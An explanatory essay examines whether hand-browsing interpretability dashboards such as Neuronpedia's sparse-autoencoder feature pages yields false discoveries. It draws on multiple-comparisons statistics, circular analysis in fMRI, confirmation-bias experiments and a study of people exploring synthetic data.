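# Does browsing a model's internals by hand produce false discoveries?

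## How people browse a model's internals, and what a false discovery is

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what each part of a neural network responds to and how the parts combine to produce an output. Much of the daily work is interactive exploration, or browsing. A researcher opens a page about one small part of a network, reads the texts that make it respond most strongly, decides what the texts have in common, and chooses the next part to look at based on that result.

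Browsing a model's internals can lead to a false discovery, which is a reported pattern or explanation that is not true of the network in the sense claimed. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review with 29 authors, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) wrote that mistaking hypotheses for conclusions has "regrettably been commonplace" in the field. That doesn't show whether browsing caused these mistakes, or whether analyses planned in advance would have made fewer of them.

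### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into lists of numbers as it passes through the model's layers. A neuron is a single unit of the network, and its activation is the number it outputs. Early researchers tried to give each neuron a meaning, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which says that a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions if only a few of them are present at once. Under this hypothesis, each concept corresponds to a direction, which is a weighted mixture of many activations. A feature is a direction that researchers take to stand for one concept.

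The popular tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, built one for a model that sorts news articles into four topics. At the layer they chose, each token gives a vector x of 768 numbers. Leaving out a constant term, the SAE approximates it as

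x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f₆₁₄₄d₆₁₄₄

Each d is a fixed direction in the dictionary. Each f is zero or positive and measures how strongly its feature is active on the token. For each token, at most eight of the 6,144 f's can be above zero. Training adjusts the directions and the rule for computing the f's until the sum is close to x.

Training rewards only a close copy made from few terms, so people find out afterwards, largely by reading, whether the directions match concepts they recognise. The copy is also imperfect. In an experiment cited by Sharkey and colleagues, replacing GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a 16-million-feature dictionary made it predict text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power. They also report that SAEs trained on general text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted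 text had one. So a feature depends partly on the autoencoder and its training text.

### What a feature dashboard contains

The developer Johnny Lin started the public website Neuronpedia in 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. For a while it was a game in which players guessed what neurons responded to. Lin (2025) reports in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that players submitted over 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. The site shifted to serving researchers in early 2024.

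By late November 2026 Neuronpedia offered a search over 50 million features and similar directions. Users can search the text of the labels, or run their own text through a model and see which features respond most. The models range from GPT-2 Small to 2026 releases such as Gemma 4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The site also draws graphs of how features feed into one another on a given prompt. In its latest post, Neuronpedia announced 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million community explanations. Users with no particular target can click a button on the *Gemma-2-27B* page to open a random feature.

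Each feature has its own dashboard. Neuronpedia's dashboard for feature 15813 in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small, for example, has two labels at the top, both written by AI models. They are "words related to steering, including steering wheel and steering committee" and the broader "terms related to directing or controlling actions or processes". Below them is the activation density, the share of tokens on which the feature is active, here 0.011%. The dashboard draws on 24,576 passages of web text, each 128 tokens long, or about 3.1 million tokens. If the density comes from those passages, the feature is active on roughly 350 tokens.

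Another panel lists the tokens whose next-word scores the feature raises most, starting with "steer", "steered", "steering" and "wheel". These numbers come from projecting the feature's direction straight onto the model's vocabulary, so they leave out any effect the feature has through later layers.

A typical dashboard centres on the top-activating examples, which are short snippets of text around the tokens where the feature responds most strongly. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, the site's guide to these pages, also describes a box for testing the feature on one's own text, votes and scores for the labels, comments, and lists for saving finds. The AI labels rely on the same strong examples that the human reads. For example, Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* method gives the labelling model 24 tokens around the strongest activation and the top ten output tokens.

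### One browsing session

Suppose a researcher presses the random button and lands on the steering feature. The labels come first on the page, so the researcher has an explanation in mind before reading anything else. The list of output tokens includes "wheel", "wagon", "chair", "contrace" and "boat". People steer boats, and a steering committee has a chair, so most of these fit the labels well enough. "Contrace", presumably the start of "contraceptive", doesn't fit, but it is easy to ignore.

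The researcher next reads the top-activating examples. If they mention steering, the researcher settles on a label and tests it by typing in a few sentences, such as one about a ship's captain and one about a committee. The site's makers introduced this test box because the strongest examples "can be misleading". *Announcing Neuronpedia as a platform to accelerate research* calls typing in text a weak form of red teaming, which means trying to break one's own idea. How weak it is depends on the sentences chosen. A sentence about managing a hospital would help to separate the two labels, but a researcher who already believes the steering label has little reason to think of it.

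When a feature doesn't respond to a test sentence, a researcher can also easily excuse the failure by supposing that some context was missing. Kerrigan and colleagues found that a feature may respond differently to a snippet copied from the examples into the test box, because words outside the snippet had contributed to the original response.

Researchers may then intervene by changing an activation and seeing what happens to the output. They can remove an activation, or swap in one from another prompt. For example, swapping activations from "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is" shows which parts of the network matter for answering Rome instead of Paris. Neuronpedia offers steering, which adds a feature's direction to the model's activations while it writes. The user sets the strength, the randomness of the output and the random seed, and can keep adjusting them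 until the text changes in an interesting way.

The researcher then moves on to other features, spending only a few seconds on most of them because they are dull or unreadable. After an hour, the researcher may have notes on five features out of eighty, and those five go into a shared list or a paper. The checks of the other seventy-five were implicit comparisons, which still count as tests even though they turned up nothing of interest and nobody will report them.

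Kerrigan and colleagues let five PhD students explore the news model freely for 30 minutes and suggested questions to consider, including whether any features were surprising or unintuitive. Their tool can also rank features by how closely they are associated with a particular kind of mistake, so it does some of the selection before anyone reads an example. The study measured whether the tool was usable (it scored 79 out of 100 on a standard questionnaire) but did not check whether the students' conclusions about the model were true.

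### Four ways the claim can be false

Suppose the researcher reports that GPT-2 Small has learned the concept of steering, that feature 15813 represents it, and that the model relies on this feature when it writes about vehicles. Some of these claims can be true while others are false.

The snippets on the page may share a pattern only by chance, in which case a new sample of text would not show it. This is unlikely for a feature that responds to one rare word, but plausible when the examples share only a mood or a vague theme. It also becomes more likely as the researcher opens more features.

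The pattern may also be real but not come from anything the network learned. A network with random weights still turns different words into different activations, so the strongest examples for some direction inside it may well share a word. Someone browsing that network could therefore find a "steering feature" too. Sharkey and colleagues note that reading top examples often gives plausible explanations even for arbitrary directions. A reader of *Announcing Neuronpedia as a platform to accelerate research* asked how one would notice if SAEs were picking up structure in the data rather than in the network.

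The label someone gives a feature may be too narrow or too broad. Kerrigan and colleagues show a feature whose strongest examples are all about nuclear weapons. Its weaker examples include troops in Afghanistan, threats from Pakistan and an Israeli report of a planned attack, which looks more like international conflict in general. Another feature seems to be about the Space Shuttle, but its weaker examples include someone being "shuttled" from one place to another. Someone who reads only the strongest examples will choose the narrow label. The broad label may not always be better, since weak activations tend to be noisier and may matter less.

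Labels can also be too general. When Neuronpedia's team ran existing AI labellers on a model trained only on Python code, they got descriptions like "snippets of code", which are true of everything that model reads. A labeller written for Python instead produced "for loop and its iterable" (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*).

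Finally, the feature may respond to the right concept but play no part in the behaviour. Top-activating examples are correlational, showing when a feature is active but not how the network uses it. Kerrigan and colleagues make this point about their own rankings. A feature for sports statistics is active on articles that the model correctly files under Sports, but the model might classify them without using that feature. Steering is only partial evidence that a feature is used, because pushing a direction hard can change the text even if the model normally makes little use of that direction. Removing the feature and checking whether the behaviour suffers is a more telling test.

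Since a claim can have any of these faults, one kind of check isn't enough.

| Fault | What happens on fresh text | What would expose the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Chance pattern | The pattern disappears | Fresh text |
| Pattern not due to learning | The pattern holds | The same analysis on a network with random weights |
| Label too narrow or too broad | The label fits the strongest cases again | Weaker activations and near misses |
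| No part in the behaviour | The pattern holds | Removing the feature and watching the output |

Whether browsing produces a false discovery depends on what the researcher claims. "The strongest examples for this feature in this collection of web text mention steering" is a modest claim that anyone can check by looking at the examples. It becomes a false discovery when the researcher presents it as a claim about what the network has learned or how it works.

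### Exploration and confirmation

Statisticians faced this problem long before anyone browsed a model's features. In *Styles of data analysis, and their implications for statistical computing* (1980), Tukey called exploratory data analysis "detective work". A fictional detective does well by finding many clues, some of them misleading. Tukey held that good exploratory tools likewise turn up many indications, not all of which will hold up in further data. On this view, exploring normally produces some false leads, and a method that never produced any would probably miss real patterns. In *We need both exploratory and confirmatory* (1980), Tukey added that finding the question is often more important than finding the answer.

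Tukey uses "confirmation" in a stricter sense than usual. He calls computing a standard error or a significance test critical analysis, which can use the same data that suggested the idea. The analysis is confirmatory only if it uses an "unexplored body of data" and was settled by earlier exploration, theory, convention or the plan for collecting the data. A high score therefore confirms a label only if the scoring used texts that had no part in suggesting it.

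Tukey admitted that the two stages often overlap and that researchers can't always prevent this, since any economist studying the twentieth century already knows about the depression that began in 1929. Interpretability researchers are better placed than economists because anyone with access to a model can get new data by running another million tokens through it.

Some statisticians think the contrast between exploratory and confirmatory analysis is overdrawn. Andrew Gelman argues in *"Exploratory data analysis" and "confirmatory data analysis" are the same thing* (2025) that graphs and p-values are both ways of checking a model against data. This fits browsing fairly well, since someone who finds a row of snippets striking is comparing them with some idea of what a meaningless feature would look like. But the comparison stays in the person's head, and few people have seen many meaningless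 features. On Gelman's view, browsing is a kind of test, but its findings still need checking on unexplored data, because a test on the data that suggested an idea is weak.

### More false discoveries than what?

The claim that browsing inflates false discoveries means that some other way of working would produce fewer, and there are at least three candidates for that alternative.

The comparison condition could be a static display. An experimenter would give two groups the same activations, but let one group click, filter and type in its own text while the other read a fixed page. If both groups made equally many false claims, that would rule out only the interaction as a cause, because the fixed page might also be misleading its readers.

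The alternative to browsing by hand could be a fixed plan, where a researcher decides beforehand which features to examine and how to judge them, instead of choosing each feature after seeing the last. A plan doesn't necessarily prevent chance findings. For example, a researcher could plan to score all 24,576 features in the steering feature's dictionary and report the best hundred. Some of those hundred may rank that high by chance, even though nobody picked them by hand.

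Or it could be confirmation, which separates claims that went straight from the screen into a paper from claims that first passed a test on fresh data. Mark Rubin and Chris Donkin, whom Gelman quotes in *Exploratory and confirmatory data analysis* (2022), describe confirmatory tests as planned tests of hypotheses that came before the data, and exploratory tests as unplanned tests of hypotheses that came after. That is a reasonable description of common practice, but unplanned browsing can also lead to a confirmatory test. A researcher can browse without a plan, write down a guess, and then test it on text nobody has looked at. That person may well report fewer false discoveries than the planner with the hundred best scores.

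So evidence about one of these comparisons is not evidence about the others. A study that compared unconfirmed browsing with a planned and confirmed analysis would vary both planning and confirmation, and could not show which one made the difference.

"More false discoveries" can mean a larger number of them or a larger share. The false discovery rate is the expected share of reported discoveries that are false. Someone who browses and reports forty features may publish more false claims than a colleague who tests four, even if the share of false claims is the same for both.

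## Why many looks and one-sided displays lead to error

Suppose that a feature with no meaning has a 5% chance of looking meaningful to someone who opens its dashboard. A researcher who opens one such feature will correctly pass over it 95% of the time. If the looks are independent of one another, the chance of passing over m such features in a row is 0.95 multiplied by itself m times. The chance of at least one false hit is therefore

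1 − 0.95^m

The chance of at least one false positive is then 40% after 10 looks, 64% after 20 and 98% after 80. This is the multiple comparisons problem, in which checking more patterns makes it more likely that at least one looks real by chance.

The researcher who opened eighty features in an hour kept notes on five. If all eighty were meaningless and each had a 5% chance of seeming meaningful, the expected number of false hits would be 80 × 0.05 = 4, even if the looks were not independent. A list of five is therefore about what the researcher would get from a network with nothing to find. But 5% is only the usual cut-off in statistical tests. Nobody knows the rate for a person reading snippets, and it may be much higher for someone who accepts a vague mood as a pattern.

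Searching a whole model can produce hundreds of chance matches. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) used AI models to describe all 458,752 neurons in the MLP layers of Meta's chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their organisation, Transluce, built an interface for searching the descriptions. If one neuron in a thousand matches a user's idea by chance, a search over all of them turns up about 459 spurious matches. The team described each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, so at the same rate a search over every description would turn up about 918. If three neurons really do track the concept, the user has to find them among hundreds that don't.

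### Family-wise error and the false discovery rate

Statisticians measure the error in a whole set of tests in two main ways. The family-wise error rate is the probability of making at least one false discovery in the set. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of discoveries that are false, with the share counted as zero if there are no discoveries.

The simplest way to hold the family-wise rate at 5% is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by the number of tests. Each test's p-value, the probability of a result at least this striking if there is no real effect, must be at or below that threshold. The threshold is 0.01 for five tests. For 458,752 tests it is about one in nine million, which many real but modest effects will fail to meet.

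*Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) proposed controlling the FDR instead. The two rates are equal when no effect in the set is real, and the FDR is smaller otherwise. A researcher who expects some real effects can therefore use a more lenient test and still limit the share of false discoveries.

Suppose a researcher has labels for five features and tests on new text whether each label predicts its feature's activation better than chance. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit. The limit is the p-value's rank divided by the number of tests, times the false discovery rate the researcher will tolerate. If that rate is 0.05, the five limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05.

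| Label | p-value | Limit | No correction | Bonferroni | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.01 | accept | accept | accept |
| B | 0.023 | 0.02 | accept | reject | accept |
| C | 0.028 | 0.03 | accept | reject | accept |
| D | 0.045 | 0.04 | accept | reject | reject |
| E | 0.600 | 0.05 | reject | reject | reject |

The researcher starts at the bottom and moves up until a p-value is within its limit. E and D are over their limits, so the first to qualify is C. The researcher then accepts C and everything above it, including B, even though B is over its own limit.

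If the tests are independent, this keeps the FDR at or below 5% on average over many such analyses. It doesn't guarantee anything about these three labels or control which discoveries are false. A list of a hundred features with an FDR of 5% will contain about five errors. These may well be among the most interesting entries, because simple features, such as one for the word "the", are hard to mislabel.

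The calculation must also use the true number of tests. Suppose the researcher chose the five labels after looking at eighty features, and the other seventy-five would have given p-values above 0.05. The limit for the smallest p-value is then 0.05/80, or about 0.0006, and the procedure accepts none of the five. A researcher who forgets the implicit comparisons will incorrectly use 5 as the number of tests instead of 80.

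### One test that could have been many others

A researcher can have this problem after running only one test. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, write T(y; φ) for a test on data y, where φ is the set of choices behind the test, such as which cases to exclude and which groups to compare. If the researcher fixes φ beforehand, the p-value is valid. A researcher who is fishing runs the test with many versions of φ and reports the best result. Gelman and Loken think that most researchers instead run one test, T(y; φ(y)), whose choices depend on the data, and would have run a different, equally reasonable test had the data been different.

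Their example is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a mathematics test when its questions are about health care or the military. The researchers expect context to matter. They can explain an effect that appears only among men by saying that men are more ideological, or one that appears only among women by saying that women are more sensitive to context. They might also leave out independents, or compare partisans with everyone else. Each version fits the theory, so the real chance of finding "significant" support is far above 5%, even though the researchers compute only one p-value and never feel that they are fishing for a result.

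Gelman and Loken point out that a p-value is by definition a statement about what would happen with other data, so anyone who relies on one has to consider what they would have done with those data. This is also why counting looks isn't enough. The American Statistical Association advises researchers to disclose how many analyses they conducted. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, agreed but said that a valid p-value also requires knowing which analyses they would have done on different data. Nobody can count those exactly, so it is hard to correct for them by dividing the 5% significance threshold by the number of analyses. Rubin (2017), in *An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem*, compares such adjustments with preregistration, sensitivity analyses and abandoning this framework of error rates.

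A researcher who labels a feature after reading its examples is in the same position. Suppose the researcher suspects that a feature tracks flattery and compares its activation on flattering and neutral prompts. The researcher would count a higher average on the flattering prompts as support. If the averages were equal, the researcher might notice a higher peak, or a difference only in long prompts or only at the last token, and could easily explain any of these as a sign of flattery too.

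Pu and Kay argue in *The Garden of Forking Paths in Visualization* that interactive tools may make the problem worse, because a user can slice a dataset in possibly hundreds of ways within seconds. They cite an experiment in which most of the insights people reported from synthetic data were false. A fast tool increases both the number of comparisons and the number of forks, but one can be high while the other is low. The Transluce team made a huge number of comparisons with few forks, because it applied one fixed procedure to every neuron. A person who spends an afternoon on a single feature makes few comparisons but may pass many forks, so a plan made in advance would help that person more than it would help the team.

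### Selecting and measuring on the same data

Brain imaging researchers have faced a problem similar to that of searching through a model's neurons. A functional MRI scan measures changes in blood oxygen in tens or hundreds of thousands of small cubes of tissue, called voxels, and researchers have to choose which to analyse in detail.

In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) investigated published correlations that looked too high. Noise in two measurements limits how strongly they can correlate. If a personality questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8 and a brain scan has one of 0.7, even a perfect underlying relationship should produce a correlation of only about √(0.8 × 0.7), or 0.75. Yet some articles reported 0.88 or 0.96. Vul and colleagues asked the researchers how they had calculated their correlations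 and got answers for 53 articles. In 28 of these, the researchers had selected voxels for their correlation with the questionnaire, then used the same data to report how strong that correlation was.

To show how selecting the strongest of many correlations can mislead, Vul and colleagues correlated the temperature on an Alaskan island with 3,315 stocks over ten trading days. They kept only the strongest correlations, which averaged −0.87. They also simulated experiments with 10 people and 10,000 voxels of pure noise. About a hundred voxels in such an experiment would pass a 1% threshold by chance, and the selected voxels together gave a very high correlation and a convincing scatterplot.

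This error, known as circular analysis or double dipping, differs from the multiple comparisons problem. A correction for multiple comparisons makes it harder to declare that an effect exists, but it doesn't fix the estimate of the effect's size. Voxels that pass a high threshold tend to be those where noise raised the measured effect, so the estimate is too large even when the effect is real.

Circular analysis can also produce an effect where none exists. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues scanned people who were looking at pictures of objects and doing one of two tasks. They selected voxels using all the data, then used the activity in those voxels to predict the object category and the task. Both predictions were over 90% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. The same analysis gave equivalent results on random numbers. When the team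 selected the voxels on separate data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy fell to chance for the task but only to about 75% for the object category. So one of the two findings was real, and the circular analysis had made them look equally good.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues also reviewed the 134 functional MRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them and could not tell whether another 20 contained one. They didn't conclude that the main claims of these papers were false, since a paper's argument may not depend on the affected result and the distortion may be small.

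Researchers who study models can easily make the same mistake. Suppose someone writes five honest and five deceptive prompts, then looks for a neuron that is on for one kind and off for the other. If every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were on or off at random for each prompt, a given neuron would separate the ten prompts perfectly with probability 2/1,024, and about 896 neurons in the model would do so by chance. A researcher could pick one of them and report that it classifies the prompts with 100% accuracy, but that accuracy would result only from how the neuron was chosen.

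*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives an example with biological neurons that doesn't involve a large search. Researchers find no overall change in firing after some manipulation, so they split the cells by how active they were beforehand. The cells that started low seem to increase their firing, but some of them started low only because of noise and would have risen anyway. The same could happen to someone who sorts a model's features by their activation on one batch of text and then looks for changes in the next batch.

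### Testing only the cases that should fit

Even an unbiased reader would make the errors described so far, but people also tend to look for evidence in a one-sided way. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule. He asked them to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers, and told them after each proposal whether it fitted. The rule was that the numbers increase. A student who thought it was "numbers going up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and would hear "yes" every time.

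Only six students got the rule right on their first announcement. They had tried eight sets on average, and often tried sets that went against the ideas they had written down. The 22 students whose first announcement was wrong had tried fewer than four on average. Even after Wason told students that a rule was wrong, about half of the next sets they proposed still fitted it.

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, think this experiment shows people using a "positive test strategy", which is more reasonable than the confirmation bias it is often cited as evidence of. People using this strategy check cases where they expect the property to be present or already know it is. Wason designed his task so that this would fail, because every set that goes up by two also fits the broader rule. When the property is rare and the hypothesis covers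 about the right number of cases, positive tests are the better way to find a mistake.

Suppose a feature is active on a share p of tokens and its label also fits a share p of tokens. Let e be the share of tokens where the label fits but the feature is inactive. Because the two sets are the same size, there must be an equal share e where the feature is active but the label doesn't fit. A random token that fits the label then exposes an error with probability e/p, and a random token that doesn't fit exposes one with probability e/(1 − p). The first probability is (1 − p)/p times the second. For the steering feature in GPT-2 Small, which is active on 0.011% of tokens, a token that fits the label is about 9,000 times as likely to expose an error, so it is sensible to type sentences about steering into the test box.

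The calculation fails when the label is much too narrow, because all the positive tests may then succeed, as they did for Wason's students. Choi and colleagues had an AI model read examples that strongly activated a neuron and propose several descriptions of it. Another model then predicted the neuron's activations from each description alone, and they scored the description by how well the predictions correlated with the real values. "Word fragments" such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. A description about stability, reliability and quality, with "stable" as an example, scored 0.08. A person who believed the stability description would probably test it with a sentence containing "stable", and the neuron would probably respond because the word contains "stab".

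Klayman and Ha advise testing the cases most likely to prove the hypothesis wrong, whether or not they fit it. A random sentence without the word "stable" is a poor test, but "the cab was late" is a good one for anyone who has thought of the rival description. Klayman and Ha also describe a version of Wason's task by Tweney and colleagues in which the experimenter sorted sets into "DAX" and "MED" instead of answering yes or no. Students made even fewer negative tests than usual but did much better, because they had two rules to find and ran positive tests on both. Someone labelling a feature can do the same by writing down two labels and testing sentences that fit only one.

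Choosing good tests doesn't help if the researcher reads the results too generously. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warn that looking through visualisations can work as a "Rorschach test", where researchers see their own expectations in an ambiguous picture. They wrote a position paper and did not measure how often this happens with dashboards.

### What top-activating examples leave out

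Even a careful reader of a dashboard can judge only what it shows. For example, a dataset might contain 10,000 passages, 400 of them about steering, and a feature might be active on 100 passages.

| | Feature active | Feature silent |
|---|---|---|
| Passage is about steering | 90 | 310 |
| Passage is about something else | 10 | 9,590 |

Precision is how often the concept is present when the feature is active, here 90 out of 100 cases, or 90%. Recall is how often the feature is active when the concept is present, here 90 out of 400 cases, or 22.5%. The feature therefore misses more than three-quarters of the passages about steering.

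The top-activating examples all come from the "active" column, so they don't reveal how many passages about steering the feature missed. If it had missed only 10 instead of 310, its recall would be 90%, but the dashboard could show the same examples. The examples can also mislead the researcher about precision, because they are the strongest activations in the column. The ten unrelated passages may all activate the feature weakly, in which case all twenty examples the researcher sees will be about steering.

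Klayman and Ha's analysis implies that reading the top examples can only reveal passages where the feature is active and the concept is absent, because the feature is known to be active in every example. To find the 310 missed passages, a researcher has to start from the concept, for example by collecting passages about steering without looking at the feature and then counting how many activate it. Typing in a few sentences about steering is a small version of this check, as long as the researcher counts sentences that don't activate the feature as failures.

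The top examples don't measure recall, and how much this matters depends on the claim. A researcher who says "when this feature is strongly active, the text is about steering" needs only precision when activation is strong, but a company that wants to use a feature to detect dangerous requests needs recall.

### How far cheap data helps

Much of this theory comes from fields where data are scarce and noisy. Gelman and Loken acknowledge that multiple comparisons would not be a huge problem with large effects, large samples and little measurement error. Someone studying a model is often close to that situation, because the same input gives practically the same activations every time and new data are easy to collect.

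In *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, a reply to Vul and colleagues, Yarkoni (2009) agreed that the published correlations were grossly inflated, but attributed this mostly to small samples combined with strict thresholds. With ten people, a correlation has to be above roughly 0.72 to pass a one-sided test at the 1% level, so every correlation that passes will look very large. With a thousand people, the threshold is about 0.07, so chance inflates the correlations that pass much less.

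The imaginary deception neurons disappear in the same way as prompts are added. With ten random prompts, about 896 neurons separate the two kinds perfectly by chance. The expected number falls to 0.9 with twenty prompts and below 0.001 with thirty. A researcher who found a neuron on ten prompts could test it on twenty more in a few minutes.

Choi and colleagues found a case where selection caused little error. For each direction of each neuron, they generated 25 descriptions and kept the one with the highest score, which could have inflated the winning scores just as voxel selection did. They then rescored the winning descriptions for 100 random neurons on a third, held-out set of text. The scores differed by 0.04 on average, while typical scores were around 0.6. So when a researcher uses plenty of text, picking the best of 25 descriptions is a minor source of error.

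This argument has limits even for chance errors. Running more text is easy, but deciding which passages are deceptive may take a person's time, and many experiments use only a few dozen handwritten prompts. The prompts also have to vary in the right ways. If all the deceptive prompts mention money and the honest ones don't, a neuron that responds to money will seem to detect deception however many prompts are tested. A claim about language models in general also needs a sample of models. Running more text through one model can't show whether a feature would reappear in another training run, and new training runs are expensive.

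Large samples also make significance tests less useful. With a million independent samples, a correlation of 0.002 is significant at the 5% level. Hardly any feature is completely unrelated to a given concept, so with enough text, nearly every label a researcher tries will pass the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. A label that passes has some association with the feature, but people mean more than that when they say a feature represents steering. Researchers would do better to measure how strong the association is and check whether another label fits better.

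More data also won't correct a wrong label if the data is selected in the same one-sided way. Choi and colleagues mostly scored their descriptions on 20 of the strongest new examples and 5 random ones for each neuron. Although the text was new, a description could score well and still be wrong about weaker activations. They acknowledge this, and report "bible" neurons that are active on text unrelated to the Bible. They also found that the behaviour they wanted to understand sometimes depended on activations below the range their descriptions covered.

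More data can't turn a correlation into evidence that the model uses a feature. Leavitt and Morcos discuss a well-known "sentiment neuron", found in a network trained to predict text, that tracked whether a passage was positive or negative. When Donnelly and Roegiest removed it in 2019, the network could still detect sentiment almost as well. Measuring the correlation more precisely on more passages would not have tested whether the network needed the neuron. Leavitt and Morcos add that such a removal is hard to interpret, because the network learned its task with the neuron in place and other units may carry the same information.

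## Experiments with people exploring ordinary data

In the example with eighty looks, the 5% chance that a meaningless feature looks meaningful was a guess. Data visualisation researchers have measured something similar for people reading charts. They generate the data themselves, so they know which patterns are real and can count how many reported patterns are false. The data describe shoppers, sleepers and shops rather than neural networks, but the concern about false discoveries is the same.

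### Exploring data with a known truth

Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, gave 28 university students up to 15 minutes to explore a table of synthetic data. Half of the students got data about customers of a fictional shopping website, with 12 attributes such as age, income and average purchase. The other half got data from a fictional sleep study, with 10 attributes. Each table had either 300 or 1,000 rows. The students dragged attributes onto a canvas to make bar charts and heat maps, and could filter the data. The researchers told them the data was a small but representative sample, and asked for "any reliable observations" that would help to understand the site's customers or the patients' sleep.

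To make the data, the team paired the attributes at random and gave each pair a random correlation between −1 and 1. Attributes from different pairs were unrelated, so the shopping data contained 6 real relationships among 66 possible pairs of attributes, and the sleep data 5 among 45. If age and income came from different pairs, any claim that they were related was false, even if they looked related in a chart. Every student got a newly generated table. To check more complicated claims, such as one about the average age of married customers, the team generated 100 million rows from the same model.

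The students made 155 usable claims. The team reported averages per student, which correspond to these totals:

| | Pattern real | Pattern not real |
|---|---|---|
| Student claimed a pattern | 28 | 91 |
| Student claimed there was no pattern | 1 | 35 |

Of the 119 claimed patterns, 91 (76%) were false. Zgraggen and colleagues report a false discovery rate of 73.8% because they calculated the rate for each student and then averaged those rates. Their better-known figure, that over 60% of insights were false, covers all the claims, including correct remarks that two things were unrelated. By that measure, the average student was right 37.5% of the time.

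The students were nearly always right when they said there was no pattern, but this was easy because about nine in ten pairs of attributes were unrelated. Each table contained five or six real relationships, and the average student made only one correct claim that a pattern existed.

Training didn't obviously help. Students who said they knew more about statistics were slightly less accurate, although chance could easily explain this in such a small group. Accuracy didn't get worse as the session went on. Zgraggen and colleagues warn that the error rate may vary greatly between users, tools and datasets.

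### What testing the claims changed

The team then turned each claim into a statistical test. For example, to test the claim that people over 55 sleep less on average than younger people, a computer can shuffle the people between the two age groups many times and count how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much as the real ones. When a claim was vague, the team chose a reading that favoured the student.

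They ran the tests in three ways, always with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure set to 5%. The first used the rows the student had explored and counted only the claims the student had reported. The second used the same rows but also counted the student's implicit comparisons. The third used a fresh table of the same size from the same model.

The team found the implicit comparisons by recording each student's screen, voice and eye movements, then reviewing the recording with the student. An experimenter stopped at every interaction and asked what the student had been comparing. This revealed 620 comparisons that the students had not reported, four for each claim they did report. The average student made about 28 comparisons in total, or roughly one every 30 seconds.

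| How the team checked the claims | Average accuracy | Average false discovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 37.5% | 73.8% |
| Same data, reported claims only | 92.4% | 11.0% |
| Same data, implicit comparisons counted too | 96.9% | 6.2% |
| New data | 96.0% | 4.6% |

Zgraggen and colleagues emphasise the 11.0%, which is about twice what the procedure is supposed to allow. They attribute the excess to testing claims on the data that suggested them and ignoring the unreported looks. But most of the improvement came from running any test at all, even on the same data, which removed 62.8 percentage points. Counting the unreported looks removed another 4.8.

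The students seem to have mostly mistaken small, ordinary differences for real ones, an error someone can make on the first chart they look at. The test on the same data rejected most of the false claims, so those patterns weren't unusual even in the table the student was looking at. If the students had searched through many charts until they found a rare fluke, it would probably have passed that test.

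The 4.8-point gap is also uncertain. If one student's discoveries are all false instead of all true, the average over 28 students rises by 3.6 points, so one such student could account for most of the gap. Based on the spread between students, a rough 95% interval around the 11.0% runs from 2% to 20%, which includes the intended 5%. There are good theoretical reasons to count implicit comparisons, but this experiment is too small to show how much doing so helps.

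Testing missed very few real patterns. The team found only one case in which all three kinds of test failed to confirm a student's correct observation, which was that a slight majority of the women slept more than the men.

About a quarter of the students mentioned that they would want to verify a claim with a statistical test. Their notes, at least, were closer to Tukey's clues than to findings ready for publication, and a high error rate is less worrying in clues than in findings. Still, the experiment shows that unchecked claims from a session like this one can be mostly wrong, even when participants are asked for reliable ones.

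The experiment only compares unconfirmed claims with confirmed ones, so it can't show that interactive exploration caused the false discoveries. Every student used the same interactive tool, and no group read fixed charts or followed a plan.

### When real patterns are rare

The recorded comparisons also allow a rough estimate of how often students claimed a pattern that wasn't real. The students made 775 comparisons, both reported and unreported. At least 29 involved a real pattern, so at most 746 did not, and 91 of those led to a false claim. The false-claim rate for comparisons without a real pattern was therefore at least 12%, unless the eye-tracking and interviews missed many comparisons. At 12%, the chance of at least one false claim in ten such comparisons is 72%, compared with 40% at the 5% rate assumed earlier.

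The share of discoveries that are false depends on more than this rate. Suppose someone has a 12% chance of reporting a meaningless pattern and a 40% chance of reporting a real one (the 40% is made up for illustration). If a share r of the patterns that person looks at are real, the expected share of false discoveries is about

0.12(1 − r) / (0.12(1 − r) + 0.40r)

In the shopping data, where 9% of the pairs were related, the share of reported discoveries that are false comes to 75%. If 30% of the pairs were related, it would be 41%, and if half were, it would be 23%. The same person, reading charts equally well, would therefore seem less careful in a dataset with fewer real relationships.

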